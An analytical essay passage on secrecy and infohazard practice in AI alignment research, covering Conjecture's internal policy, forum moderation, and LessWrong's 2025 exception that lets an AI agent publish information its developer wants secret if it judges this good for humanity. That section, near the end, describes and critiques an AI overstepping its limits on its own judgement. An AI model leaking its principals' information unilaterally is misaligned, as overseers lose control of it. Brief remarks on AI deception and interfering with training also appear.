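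There were few obvious reviewers, at least in 2022. Conjecture thanked eight people by name for comments on its infohazard policy, and five of them (Byrnes, Christiano, Gao, Kosoy and Wentworth) were also prominent in the debates about what to publish. These people often disagreed with one another, which helps prevent shared mistakes. But they had their own research to do, and a draft that takes three readers two hours each uses most of a working day.

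Newcomers have the most trouble finding readers. Hobbhahn and Chan noted that they usually aren't in the circle that shares private documents. They told people working on a first project without a mentor not to worry much, and to contact someone senior if they still had strong reasons for concern. Nanda had often seen beginners become very stressed about this and thought they should concentrate on learning. This is good advice for nearly everyone, but it doesn't help the rare beginner who has an important idea and no reputation to persuade a busy stranger to read it. One commenter with a nearly finished interpretability paper offered to send it to the private group first if the authors provided a link, and otherwise planned to post it on LessWrong.

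Review also takes time, and authors cannot assume that a reader's silence means approval. A two-week deadline and a substitute reader would keep one busy person from accidentally blocking a post. For a small result that safety researchers could use immediately, the risk may not justify even a two-week delay.

### Review since 2025

Interpretability has become a much larger and more public field since Hobbhahn and Chan wrote. According to Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, it grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) publicly lists the field's unsolved problems, and its many co-authors include Nanda, Casper, and researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. This growth makes the unilateralist's curse worse because more people can have the same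 idea, but it also gives authors more people who could review their drafts.

Recent proposals for review in the field have focused on quality. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues called for continuous collaborative reviewing. They cited two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study found both partly right, but their methods were too inconsistent to compare. A private circle of readers might have missed this, because finding it required reading both papers and testing their claims.

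The organisers of a planned Alignment journal want to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per paper, and publish a reviewer's summary of each accepted paper's strengths and weaknesses. They tried a cheaper version at a 2025 conference, offering $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for writing the summary. They expected this to cost about $850 per paper. The first reviews came quickly, but replies after the conference were slow, so payment alone may not prevent delay.

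A journal could ask its reviewers about capabilities risks as well as quality. Bostrom and colleagues describe a precedent in biology. After some people thought two studies could help make biological weapons, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that could be misused and to seek outside advice. But the alignment journal's organisers encourage authors to post preprints and plan to announce submissions publicly once they pass an initial check, so any review for hazards would have to happen before a paper is posted or announced.

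Private reviews of forum posts are hard to learn from. A published post may thank its readers but rarely includes their advice, and a post that readers stopped leaves no public trace. Authors could keep a simple private log of what each reader predicted and what the author did. For each idea they withheld, they could note when someone else published it. After a few years, authors could use the log to see how much time secrecy had gained and which readers had judged well. A trusted third party could publish the totals without revealing the ideas.

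## Closed groups and written secrecy policies

A draft that is too risky for a public forum may still help a few other researchers. Its author can share it with a closed group, whose members can test the idea and build on it for months.

Suppose the researcher who fixed the AI booking program sends her method to five colleagues and asks them to keep it secret. One of them tells a sixth person, whom he considers part of the group. A year later, another colleague wants to include the method in a paper and doesn't know whose permission she needs. To avoid these problems, the group needs a list of members, a rule for adding people and a rule for releasing work. It also needs a penalty for leaks, or members will have little reason to follow the rules when they are inconvenient.

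Small circles of friends usually manage without written policies. In September 2022, an alignment researcher who posts as porby knew of nothing more formal than networks of people who shared Google Docs. In *Private alignment research sharing and coordination*, porby (2022) thought such networks would be hard to expand safely.

### Conjecture's three levels of secrecy

Some organisations had begun to write rules for their own staff. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) covers employees, interns and outside collaborators. The company expected some of its alignment projects to reveal ways of making AI more powerful. It published the policy so that others could hold it to account and researchers from different organisations could talk more freely, knowing what each was allowed to repeat.

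Every project at Conjecture is secret, private or public.

| Level | Who may know | How someone joins | How the project becomes more open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Named individuals | Members may object, and the coordinator has the final word | All members and the coordinator agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture and another alignment organisation | A member of a listed group can hear about it | All members agree to make it public, and so does a strong majority of trusted outsiders |
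| Public | Anyone | No restriction | Already open |

At Conjecture, each secret or private project has an access document that lists the people or groups who know about it and any facts they may share more widely. An infohazard coordinator knows every secret, settles disputes, and tracks what the company is working on and what it has decided not to pursue. Conjecture gave this job to Connor Leahy, its chief executive.

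If the researcher with the booking program worked at Conjecture, her fix would probably begin as a secret project. She and the others on the project's list could agree in writing to let colleagues know why the program overspends, but not how to stop it. The explanation would then be classified as private, while the fix would stay secret.

Under Conjecture's policy, making a project secret is much easier than publishing its results. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and Leahy has to justify a refusal. To publish the results, everyone on the list must agree to make them private and then to make them public, and the outsiders must also approve. Conjecture was considering Yudkowsky, Christiano, Wentworth and Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, as the outsiders. Outside approval gives some protection against the unilateralist's curse, but the policy has no similar check on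 a decision to keep something secret.

### What counts as a hazard

Conjecture gives five examples of information that employees should presume hazardous. They should not leak code that trains neural networks faster, a new technique for doing so, or a new theory that leads to such a technique. They also should not let outsiders learn that Conjecture has used a published technique to speed up training, or even is interested in using one. Such news would be an attention hazard because it could make other developers take a neglected paper seriously.

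All five examples concern the speed of training. An employee who makes a booking program more reliable without speeding up its training would have to decide whether the policy applies. A LessWrong user who wanted help with such decisions complained that Conjecture had published a process and left the real judgement to project leaders and the coordinator. The complaint is fair, but Conjecture may have found it hard to describe dangerous ideas in more detail without pointing people towards them.

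### Keeping a secret at work

Conjecture tells employees to share secret and private information aloud where possible, because written messages leave copies. Google Docs keeps a document's editing history, so deleting a sensitive paragraph does not remove it. Conjecture also tells employees to avoid sharing this information with their romantic partners. The company reasons that employees may trust their own partners, but if they all shared it, each would also have to trust every colleague's partner.

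The rules also apply at conferences and social events. If someone at a coffee gathering tells a Conjecture employee about an idea close to a secret project, the employee may ask how far the person has got but may not discuss the project, even if the two are unlikely to meet again. This protects the secret, but the other researcher may spend months on a problem that Conjecture has already solved.

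Conjecture's employees don't have to volunteer that they are keeping a secret. If someone asks directly, they should say that they follow a policy of withholding some information and explain why. But Conjecture also advises them to avoid implying that hazardous projects exist, usually by changing the subject. Employees can't follow both instructions if the other person repeats the question.

Conjecture asks employees and interns to sign nondisclosure agreements, and will immediately dismiss anyone who leaks intentionally, including senior leaders. Leahy decides whether a leak was intentional and has to explain his reasons to the others who know the secret. If he is the suspect, a colleague decides instead, perhaps with outside help. The company promises leniency for mistakes, since employees who fear dismissal might hide an accidental leak until it is too late to limit the damage.

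Conjecture cannot fire outside collaborators, so it relies mainly on the threat of a permanently ruined reputation when it cooperates with other organisations. It thought this threat was strong enough because alignment was such a small field, which means the threat will weaken as the field grows.

### How many people can keep a secret

Conjecture supports its rules with a short calculation. If each of 30 people has a 99% chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that everyone does is 0.99^30, or 74%. It falls to 21% if each person is 95% reliable and to 4% if each is 90% reliable. The arithmetic is correct, but the company's conclusion that secrets shared with all its staff "will leak out" is too strong for the most reliable group, which would keep them about three times in four.

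The table extends the calculation to smaller groups.

| Reliability of each person | 5 people | 10 people | 30 people | Largest group with at least a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% | 10 people |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 21% | 2 people |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 4% | 1 person |

The calculation assumes that people leak independently, but colleagues, like trusted readers, may tend to make the same mistakes. With 30 people who are each 95% reliable, the secret survives 21% of the time if they always act independently, but 58% of the time if they all act alike half the time and independently the other half. Conjecture's figures are too pessimistic if its employees' mistakes are linked in this way.

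Estimates based on average reliability are too optimistic if a few people are much less reliable than the rest. Suppose 28 employees each have a 99% chance of keeping a secret and two each have only a 39% chance. The average is still 95%, but the chance that all 30 keep the secret is only 11%. Without those two employees, it would be 75%. Choosing members carefully can therefore matter more than keeping the group small.

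Conjecture does not say how long people must keep secrets, though it notes that one month is easier than ten years. If 95% is each person's chance of keeping a secret for one year, a group of five has a 77% chance of keeping it for one year and a 46% chance for three. A group that only needs secrecy while it checks whether an idea works can have more members than one that hopes to hide the idea until somebody solves alignment.

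Dividing the company into separate projects also helps less than it seems to. Suppose Conjecture splits its 30 people into six teams of five, each with its own secret. If each person is 95% reliable, each secret has a 77% chance of being kept, but the chance that all six are kept is still 21%. Most of the benefit is that an employee who leaks can reveal only one project. People may also be more reliable when they have fewer secrets to remember, which was one of Conjecture's reasons for separating projects. Leahy is an exception, because a leak from him could reveal every project.

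### Objections on LessWrong

When Conjecture posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* on LessWrong, most of the objections were about speed. One commenter, who apparently worked at Lightcone, opposed consensus decisions in any organisation that needs to move fast, and wanted one person to decide, perhaps subject to a veto by several others. Another pointed out that a secret becomes harder to release as more people learn it, because each of them gains a veto over its release.

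Large groups are more likely to leak and slower to agree, because in both cases the members' individual probabilities multiply. If each of ten members independently has a 90% chance of agreeing to a release, all ten will agree 35% of the time. If only eight votes were needed, the release would pass 93% of the time.

The Lightcone commenter also expected outside reviewers to take months over a decision that should take days, and suggested recruiting them as voters who promise an answer within, say, a month. This is better than dropping outside approval, because the members of a secret project may all share the same mistaken idea of its risks.

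The same commenter disliked having only one person who knew every secret, because Leahy could not discuss the company's whole strategy with anybody and a busy coordinator could hold up every project. The commenter recommended telling a second person everything and setting deadlines for the coordinator, such as two days to answer a request to add a collaborator to a secret project. If both people are 99% reliable, adding the second raises the chance of a leak from 1% to about 2%. That increase seems acceptable, since the second person could tell the chief executive when he is wrong.

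Someone else suggested preparing approved statements for employees to rehearse, so they would not have to judge mid-conversation what an answer might reveal. However, the collected statements would themselves be sensitive.

### Whether Conjecture followed and revised the policy

Conjecture planned to review the policy every quarter. A commenter asked for a public report after six months but noted that secrecy might make one difficult to write. The company published its retrospective, *Conjecture*, after four months, in November 2022. In it, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) wrote that the policy was binding on all employees and that the company would continue to keep hazardous information separate. They did not say how many projects were secret, whether anything had leaked, or whether outsiders had ever voted on a release.

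Many people had praised Conjecture's policy, but after four months Leahy and colleagues knew of only one other organisation that had privately adopted a similar policy, and none that had publicly committed to one. Conjecture's plan for easier cooperation had therefore made little progress, because it depended on several organisations using compatible rules.

Conjecture later put an edited version on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), which keeps the July 2022 date and the same levels and penalties. Conjecture removed the names of possible outside reviewers and a promise to write, after a few months' trial, better guidelines for choosing a project's level. The section on leaks still mentions a list of "Trusted Sources", but the list is gone. Readers can no longer tell who would approve a release, though the changes may only have been meant to tidy the text for a general audience.

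Beren's August 2023 essay is the closest thing to an inside account. He had worked at Conjecture, but he does not name the organisations he criticises, so his complaints may not all concern that company. He writes that people who could not tell colleagues about their work became isolated and lost the chance to think aloud with one another. He adds that worries about infohazards sometimes stopped people from sharing public papers, which left alignment researchers less informed about AI.

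Conjecture had foreseen that secret projects could be lonely, especially for young immigrants who socialised mostly with colleagues, and that lonely people might be more likely to leak. Two employees volunteered as confidants. The company also considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects, or letting a trusted friend know a project's outline without its details, but it promised neither.

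It also said that access to secrets was not a sign of status, since a junior engineer might know things that a senior one did not. Beren saw access become a sign of status anyway. People in higher positions had more access and also decided what counted as hazardous, so working on a secret project showed that an employee was trusted. A written rule can't easily prevent this, because people left off a list of trusted employees know that they were left off.

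Beren's most serious warning is that leaders can defend a bad decision by claiming to have secret reasons for it. They could also use secrecy to stop employees from telling each other about mistreatment, or to threaten whistleblowers. He gives no specific case, so this part of his essay is mainly evidence of possible abuses. Critics of Conjecture point out that its policy has no legal force. The nondisclosure agreements restrict what employees say but do not stop the company from changing its own rules.

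Conjecture also had commercial reasons for secrecy. By November 2022 it was building products, and a method for training networks faster would be valuable as a trade secret. A commenter on Beren's essay, probably Byrnes, understood that the company wanted to be ahead of everyone else in some aspects of capabilities. The policy limits whom employees may tell about a discovery but does not stop Conjecture from using the discovery to build more powerful AI.

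### A pledge about use

Nate Soares of MIRI proposed a network to address this gap. Its members, who could work for different organisations, would promise not to use what they learned to advance the capabilities frontier, and would share their research freely with one another. He was thinking mainly of interpretability research. He thought the field was not yet close to dangerous insights and that secrecy would slow its growth. But if the field succeeded, he thought it would probably produce serious capabilities improvements before it made AI safe, so researchers would need to stop publishing before those improvements emerged.

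Soares did not explain how people would join or what would happen to someone who broke the promise. Breaches would be hard to prove. An engineer who learns from the network why a model fails cannot easily forget it at work, and if she then improves her employer's model, the other members may never know where the idea came from. Such a network would be safest if it excluded people who build leading models, but they are also best placed to apply a safety method to those models.

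### porby's private hub

porby wanted a way for strangers to share risky work. In one of porby's imagined cases, an independent researcher finds a trick that makes models safer but would also be very useful to developers, and has no trusted contacts. In another, a researcher wants to know whether anyone is already working on a topic, but asking in public would draw attention to it. Employees of a large company might also have alignment results that the company won't publish because they could reveal its product plans.

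As a solution, porby proposed a central hub where anyone could submit a question, paper or dataset, but few people could read the submissions. Each item would have its own access requirements, backed by contracts. Staff with wide access would notice when two submissions were related and put the submitters in touch. porby did not intend the hub to hold the most dangerous secrets, so ordinary security would be enough.

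One difficulty with the plan was that a company might not want its employees reading confidential work from outside, since people could later accuse it of using that work. The hub could also encourage capabilities research by giving researchers a place to share it. porby thought this acceptable because the hub would mainly attract people who already worried about publication, and because some important alignment discoveries may be impossible to make without also improving capabilities.

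porby then asked about a dozen people in the field. They thought the hub might be useful if it caught on, but it did not solve a problem that any of them was having. None was enthusiastic about connecting researchers across different levels of access, and porby expected employees of large organisations to submit only what they would also publish openly. The hub would therefore have needed to pay trusted experts to coordinate research instead of doing it. porby still believed that the field needed something of the kind, but no longer thought this design would fill the gap.

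Another LessWrong user replied that the problem affected the field as a whole, so individuals might not notice it in their own work. The user favoured a single shared space, like a company's internal chat and documents, where every member could read everything. A safety laboratory or group of laboratories could run it, and members would sign agreements not to disclose the research or compete with its owners. porby thought this more practical because nobody would have to manage access to each item. But the organisers would still have to decide whom to admit, and good LessWrong posts, personal references and a past research grant are imperfect evidence that someone can keep a secret.

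A larger group is also a better target for espionage. An EA Forum user who considered restricting part of a forum worried that governments would try to hack it and companies would plant spies in the community. Conjecture designed its policy mainly to prevent accidental leaks and set aside deliberate attacks like these.

### Keeping everything inside one organisation

Employment provides most of what a closed group needs. An employer knows who its staff are, interviews candidates, and can dismiss those who leak. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* recommends a central organisation that is open internally and closed to outsiders, with several small teams trying different approaches. The post describes MIRI as the natural candidate but says it had not lived up to its potential.

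This design avoids the isolation that Beren described, because colleagues can discuss anything with one another. But if the organisation has 30 employees who are each 95% reliable, any one secret has a 21% chance of being kept, the figure that led Conjecture to separate its projects. Outside researchers also can't use the organisation's results or correct its mistakes.

The larger laboratories have said less than Conjecture about how they decide what to publish. According to a statement quoted by a LessWrong user, Anthropic regarded no field of research as automatically safe to publish, weighed the likely safety benefit of each release against the risk of speeding up AI, and had a formal infohazard review for difficult cases. The user noted that Anthropic had not made its procedure as public as Conjecture's. Outsiders therefore do not know who decides or how often a review stops publication.

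### Researchers who refuse secrets

porby's trouble in finding volunteers reflects how tiring secrets are to keep. Some researchers ask people not to tell them any. *The true cost of fences* argues that this can make leaks more likely. Suppose Beth needs advice from Aaron, who won't listen to anything hazardous. Beth thinks that his advice could help prevent a catastrophe, so she is tempted to persuade herself that her idea is safer than it is, or to tell him a few details that seem harmless. Aaron refuses secrets because he would take great care over them, but his refusal leads her to be less careful.

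The post tells researchers like Aaron to take this effect into account. If they still refuse, it suggests hiding the reason or giving a false one. Lying seems like a bad solution, because closed groups depend on their members' honesty. Aaron could instead name a colleague who is willing to hear such ideas. A commenter thought the post exaggerated the problem, and its author agreed that many limits on conversation are harmless.

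### Which discussions moved, and who lost access

Nobody appears to have counted how many discussions have moved from the forums to private channels, and most first-hand accounts date from 2021 to 2023. These accounts mention unfinished research, methods for making AI more powerful, and arguments about how soon powerful AI will arrive. One commenter on Conjecture's policy asked how to convince a friend that powerful AI is close without discussing capabilities. The two could discuss capabilities privately, but other forecasters wouldn't see the evidence.

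Some private discussions reach the public later. Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, debated alignment in a chat one September, and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn added comments in a Google Doc. Forum users got to read all of it more than two months later. Tallinn had agreed in advance to let others share his comments, provided that they respected any limits on the original discussion. Agreements like this make later publication much easier because nobody has to track down every participant for permission.

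Other discussions leave whole groups uninformed. In one forum thread, a user had the impression that technical researchers increasingly doubted that any feasible amount of safety research could make advanced AI both safe and competitive, in which case the world would probably need to coordinate to slow AI down. People working on AI governance, who would have to arrange this, seemed unaware of these doubts. A respondent with experience of that group had the same impression, and praised the user for publishing the useful part of some private information. If they were right, the people who most needed to know about this belief hadn't heard of it, even though it was hardly secret.

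Newcomers lose the most from secrecy. Someone who had just started alignment research told porby that they wanted feedback to steer them away from useless ideas. They recorded their thoughts in a Slack channel for a mentor to read, but did not know whom to trust with the potentially harmful ones. porby recommended asking publicly about safe or well-known topics and using direct messages for others, and admitted dropping several lines of research because of such risks. Independent researchers may also waste time on problems that laboratories have already solved in private.

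However, much work stays private for reasons unrelated to infohazards, so relaxing secrecy norms would not bring it into the open. Leahy and colleagues said that interpretability researchers had many small unpublished experiments worth sharing. Conjecture had delayed its own results by polishing them, partly to impress funders and partly to avoid embarrassment. It decided to publish rougher work sooner. Neel Nanda added that academics often hide partial results because a rival who publishes first can make their work much less valuable.

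Private work can easily lead to duplication, though there is little direct evidence of how often this happens. If six groups each choose at random from 20 equally promising projects, there is a 56% chance that at least two choose the same one. Some repetition is useful, since a second team may catch the first team's error, but only if the teams eventually compare results. Conjecture relied on its coordinator to notice overlaps inside the company. Coordinators from different organisations could compare project lists, but they would have to reveal to each other which secret projects exist, and Conjecture wanted as few people as possible to know that.

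## What moderators and forum software do

Moderators of a public forum usually see a post at about the same time as other readers, so they can only limit how many more people see it. A closed group, by contrast, can decide who will see an idea before anyone reads it.

### What the written rules cover

None of the three forums appears to have a written rule specifically about AI capabilities. The EA Forum comes closest, with its rule about information hazards. An earlier version of that rule, in the EA Forum's *How to use the Forum*, which the site replaced in April 2022, mentioned only deletion. Moderators can now also edit a post, so they could cut one risky paragraph and leave the rest.

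The EA Forum's moderators say they try to intervene lightly and do not remove everything that users report. They will discuss whether a revised version of a removed post would be acceptable. According to the EA Forum's *Some moderation team principles*, a moderator can make a suggestion or give a warning alone but should consult the team before imposing a ban or other restriction. This offers some protection against a moderator who is unusually easily alarmed. The team also wants someone outside it to review every appeal, although in infohazard cases this means one more person learns the hazardous information.

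LessWrong welcomes posts on practically any topic. Its team removes obvious spam and criminal material, and reserves the right to remove, "to a very limited degree", material that seriously threatens the site's values, mission or culture. Team members expected to use this power extremely rarely, but kept it because they could imagine regretting a promise never to delete anything. The power might cover a dangerous post about AI, but an author could not tell from the wording. The site's guidance is clearer about its information hazards tag, which is for discussing the subject, not for posting actual hazards.

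The Alignment Forum's moderators have less control over who sees a post, because taking it off their site would leave the copy on LessWrong.

### Roko's basilisk

The best-known removal on LessWrong was of a July 2010 post that did not concern capabilities. In it, a user called Roko argued that a future superintelligent AI might punish people who had known about threats to humanity's survival but had not given all they could to reduce them, especially people who had thought about this argument. The argument became known as Roko's basilisk, after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because hearing it supposedly put a person in danger. Yudkowsky later wanted to reserve the word "infohazard" for information that harms the people who know it, as this argument allegedly could.

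Yudkowsky replied angrily, deleted the post and its comments, and banned discussion of the subject. He gave two reasons in his reply, which LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* reproduces. He did not want the post to give people nightmares, which Roko said the idea had already given someone at Yudkowsky's institute. He also thought that people who imagined such blackmail in enough detail might give a future AI a motive to carry it out.

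The ban made the argument famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor described it on RationalWiki, a site critical of LessWrong, and inferred from Yudkowsky's reaction that LessWrong users believed it. Most of them had rejected it, since an AI that already exists gains nothing by punishing people for their past actions. RationalWiki's editors also thought Roko was promoting Yudkowsky's plans for AI, when he was arguing against them. LessWrong users could not discuss the subject on their own site, so RationalWiki remained the main source for several years. In 2014 the webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk, and the magazine *Slate* called it the most terrifying thought experiment of all time.

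The ban was over by October 2015, although moderators could still delete low-quality discussions of the subject. In later posts on Reddit, Yudkowsky said he had been foolish to shout at Roko and call him an idiot. He also regretted not making clear that he thought Roko's argument was wrong. But he defended the deletion, saying he had feared that some unknown variant of the argument might be dangerous and saw no benefit to anyone in reading it. He added that experts should never discuss such a hazard, even to explain why it doesn't work, in case somebody finds a way to make it work.

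This defence works only for information that is useless to everyone. A post about AI capabilities nearly always has some use, if only to safety researchers, so a moderator has to weigh the benefit against the harm. The long ban is also harder to defend than the deletion, because once other sites were describing the argument, the ban protected few people and kept those who knew why the argument was wrong from saying so on LessWrong.

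LessWrong's page on the case concludes that people should be careful about visibly suppressing a serious hazard, but warns against drawing strong conclusions from one unusual incident. The case is also famous because the removal failed. Few people would know about a dangerous post that a moderator had quietly and successfully removed that same year.

Whether removing a post is worthwhile can still depend on the risk of publicity. Suppose a post containing a capabilities idea would eventually have 2,000 readers, a moderator removes it after 100 have seen it, and a protest by users would bring the idea to another 10,000 people. With these invented numbers, removal reduces the expected number of readers only if the chance of such a protest is below 19%. The true limit is probably lower, because a protest would attract people looking for an idea that somebody thought worth hiding.

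### A written policy on deletion

While the ban was still in force, Yudkowsky wrote down the informal rules he had been following and announced them in *Meta deletion policy*. A commenter pointed out that the section on information hazards expressly excluded harm to mental health, so it did not seem to cover the basilisk, which moderators were still removing. Another noted that the policy did not oblige moderators to delete anything, and suggested adding that it did not stop them from deleting anything either. Authors could therefore learn from the rules what moderators were likely to remove, but could not be sure that any other post was safe.

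Commenters also questioned the policy's example of how repeating a hazard can do harm. A 1997 episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* contained flashing lights that made children ill. According to the policy, 685 children went to hospital, most of them after seeing the flashes replayed on the news. But according to an account quoted by one commenter, 618 had gone to hospital within about 40 minutes of the scene, before the evening's news reports. Several stations did replay the flashes, and more children fell ill, but nobody knows how many. The example still supports a warning against repeating a hazard, though the original broadcast seems to have done most of the harm.

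One commenter had run another online discussion group for more than a decade. For at least the first ten years, the group needed no written policy, and blocking spam and the occasional off-topic post was enough. This is weak evidence about infohazards, because the commenter did not say whether anyone there ever tried to post one. Someone else preferred stricter moderation but worried that it would scare away newcomers who saw it as an attack on free speech.

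One critic of the policy asked moderators to send authors a copy of any deleted work, since losing a long post is annoying even when the author accepts the decision. LessWrong's current team has said that authors can always see their deleted work and that it does not plan to change this.

### Pathogens and criticism of a health agency

Early in the coronavirus pandemic, a user asked LessWrong to delete a post criticising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The user called the post an infohazard because it might lead people to ignore official advice. Ben Pace, a LessWrong administrator, refused and published his reasons in March 2020 as *Thoughts on the Scope of LessWrong’s Infohazard Policies*.

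Pace would remove some posts. If a post described how to build a pathogen that could kill 1% or more of the world's population, he would move it back to the author's drafts, talk to the author, and put them in touch with people who had thought about the danger. He accepted that the author might have reasonable objections, but if the author seemed not to care about the harm, he would keep the material off LessWrong. The author could still publish elsewhere, but LessWrong ranks highly in search results and Pace did not want to make such a design easy to find.

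He gave three reasons for leaving the criticism of the CDC alone. People needed to know how far to trust official advice when deciding, for example, whether to go to a grocery shop. Public criticism was also most likely to improve an institution during a crisis. Finally, he thought that a scientific culture depends on the freedom to criticise powerful organisations. He acknowledged that criticism could lead to deaths if people later ignored a quarantine, but did not think it could cause an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity or its future.

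Pace's reasoning was hardest to apply to cases between these examples. Pace, an administrator who had spent hundreds of hours on the subject, first said that he could imagine removing articles on how to escape a quarantine. He later added that this example was less clear than he had thought, because people who give such advice often do so out of distrust of the government.

The person who complained replied that Pace had misunderstood. They objected mainly that the post was badly reasoned and contained factual errors, and that it told people who knew nothing about the virus to stop listening to the CDC. Another participant had taken the objection to mean that the post was true but harmful. The distinction matters to moderators because they can ask an author to correct errors, but making a true and dangerous post more accurate makes it more dangerous.

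Pace's approach is hard to extend to AI. He relied on a consensus among people who work on biological risks that nobody should publish designs for pathogens that could kill millions. Alignment researchers have no similar consensus, as the disagreement between Leake and Chan shows. A rule against posts that might contribute to an existential catastrophe could justify removing almost any technical post about AI. Pace's pathogen example suggests a narrower rule, under which moderators would remove only posts that give specific instructions for building something dangerous.

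Pace also mentioned that LessWrong's engineers had considered features for publishing work on AI capabilities and bioweapons in stages. He had spent time on how the site could support private discussion and vetting before publication. It is unclear whether the team built anything specifically for this purpose. Authors can share drafts with chosen people, which covers the first stage, but must organise any later stages themselves.

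It is also unclear whether moderators have ever removed a post for containing a capabilities idea. The procedure Pace described could leave little public evidence, because someone who follows an old link may not be able to tell whether a moderator returned the post to drafts or its author withdrew it.

### Limiting who sees a post

Besides leaving a post alone or removing it, moderators can ask the author to change it, which is the option least likely to attract attention. They or the author can also make the post harder to find. The table lists the main ways of doing this, including two proposals that may never have been implemented.

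| Method | Who can still read the material | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the post off the front page | Anyone who changes a setting or looks at the author's profile | Available on LessWrong and the EA Forum |
| Make the post unlisted | Anyone with a link | Favoured by LessWrong's team over removal in most cases |
| Return the post to drafts | The author and people the author chooses | Pace's plan for pathogen designs |
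| Encode part of the text | Anyone who decodes it | Available to EA Forum moderators for personal information |
| Show the post only to logged-in users | Anyone with an account | Proposed on LessWrong; unclear whether built |
| Show the post only to users with enough karma | Established users | Unclear whether built |

LessWrong's moderators put a post on the front page if it is relevant to the site's main interests, likely to stay useful, and written to explain rather than persuade. None of these conditions concerns danger, so a clear post about a new training method could meet all of them. Moderators also choose about three posts a week to feature and email to subscribers. In January 2025 the list had more than 30,000 subscribers, and typically over half opened the email. By not choosing a risky post, moderators could keep it out of an email that more than 15,000 people typically open.

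Moderators already use a similar method for political arguments. If a discussion on a personal blog post becomes particularly controversial, they may hide its comments from the homepage feed. They don't oppose these discussions but see no reason to draw more people into them. The same reasoning applies to attention hazards.

Authors can reduce a post's readership themselves. The EA Forum has let them untick a box that allows moderators to promote a post. Experienced users can also moderate discussions under their own posts. The researcher who left out the fix for the booking program could do this if a commenter worked it out and posted it, though anyone who had already read the comment would know the fix.

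EA Forum moderators can hide personal information by encoding it with rot13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. This is useful only against simple searches. In a discussion of the forum's *An update to our policies on revealing personal information*, one participant expected search engines to learn to read rot13 with the help of AI. Language models can already decode it, so it would be a poor way to hide a capabilities idea from a developer.

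The LessWrong user who complained about self-censorship suggested showing some posts only to logged-in readers. This would keep out casual visitors and some of the programs that collect text for AI training, which crawler rules and canary strings are also meant to control. But creating a LessWrong account takes less than 30 seconds, so this wouldn't stop anyone determined to read a post.

A minimum level of karma, the score that users earn from other people's votes, would be harder to get around, but it would still exclude the wrong people. Employees of leading laboratories have long taken part in these forums, and those with high scores could read everything, while a student who had just started alignment research could not. Karma measures whether other users like someone's writing, which is weak evidence of whether that person works for an AI developer or can keep a secret.

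Readers' votes can also make a post less prominent. Oliver Habryka has defended leaving general arguments for violence on LessWrong, though he would remove specific plans, partly because heavy downvotes and critical replies show that the community rejects those arguments. This policy avoids repeating what happened with the basilisk, when outsiders took a deletion as evidence that users believed the argument. However, downvotes can't make a capabilities idea harmless, because a training method works regardless of its score, and angry replies about its danger would suggest that it is worth trying.

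### The exception for AI agents

In 2025 LessWrong adopted a policy on AI-written text. An AI agent may normally post only with a human collaborator who puts substantial thought, effort and time into the text and vouches for it. The team made an exception for agents with information that is not widely known. If an agent has thought the matter through and believes that publishing the information would substantially increase the chance of a good future for humanity, it may submit it without a human collaborator, "even if someone would prefer that it be kept secret".

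Under the policy, an agent that is unsure whether the exception applies, or whether its information would do more good than harm, should contact a moderator. The exception is more likely to apply if the agent is the only copy, its abilities match or exceed what most experts believe AI can do, and the public does not know it exists. These conditions describe an advanced system inside a laboratory. The team seems to have had in mind something like a whistleblower, perhaps an AI that discovers its developer is hiding a serious danger. A later update to LessWrong's policy on AI-written text left the exception unchanged.

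The exception shows that LessWrong does not treat secrecy as valuable for its own sake. The test is whether publication makes a good future more likely, even if the person keeping the secret objects. This is consistent with withholding capabilities ideas, since the reason for withholding them is also their effect on the future. An agent that revealed its laboratory's faster training method would probably fail the test, while one that revealed a hidden safety failure might pass. The exception only allows an agent to submit a post and does not guarantee that moderators will leave it up.

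But the exception leaves the decision to one agent's judgement, which risks the unilateralist's curse. The policy recommends contacting a moderator only if an agent is unsure, so an agent that is confident but wrong has no reason to do so. The preference for an agent that is the only copy may reduce the problem. If 1,000 copies of an agent each had an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding to publish a harmful secret, there would be a 63% chance that at least one would publish it. In practice, copies would probably make many of the same mistakes, so the chance could be much lower.

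Commenters also found practical problems. One asked whether the public "knows" an AI exists if people have heard only its project's code name. Another wanted an email address for moderators, because developers might block an agent from visiting websites that encourage it to reveal secrets. A third thought the exception, which mentioned only humanity, should also cover information that would help AI systems themselves.

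The EA Forum's guide has no similar exception. It tentatively allows bots but requires "(bot)" in their names, and operators need permission before running one that appears human. Human authors must disclose at the top of a post if AI wrote more than 10% of it. These rules would still let an AI agent post secret information, but moderators could remove it if they considered it an information hazard.

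## Keeping posts out of AI training data

Authors also have to consider what AI systems read, which is a separate issue from LessWrong's exception for what AI agents write. Wentworth's "Nobody Cares" model assumes that developers have too little time for most posts. A commenter on his 2022 essay pointed out that a future AI system will have time to look at all of them.

A post can reach an AI system in two ways. Developers may train a model on it, which changes the model slightly and permanently. A trained model may also find the post by searching the web during a task, with the full text available to it. *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance* (Cui, Zha et al.) points out that AI companies' web crawlers serve both purposes. An author who keeps a post out of training has therefore not necessarily kept it away from models.

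The commenter did not want authors to hide their work. They thought alignment writing in training data usually does good, because it makes AI better at alignment research relative to capabilities research, though it might also help an AI understand how to deceive people. Someone replied that the whole question mattered very little, partly because, as Decaeneus had said, a powerful enough AI would think of the same ideas itself, and partly because a little extra text would not change its motives if they were strong. Another participant thought the text might matter more at an intermediate stage, when an AI is clever enough to interfere with its own training but not clever enough to foresee what could go wrong.

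### What a model could learn from posts

Authors worry that posts could teach models to do capabilities research, reveal how developers test models, or make models more likely to misbehave. A single post matters much more in some of these cases than in others.

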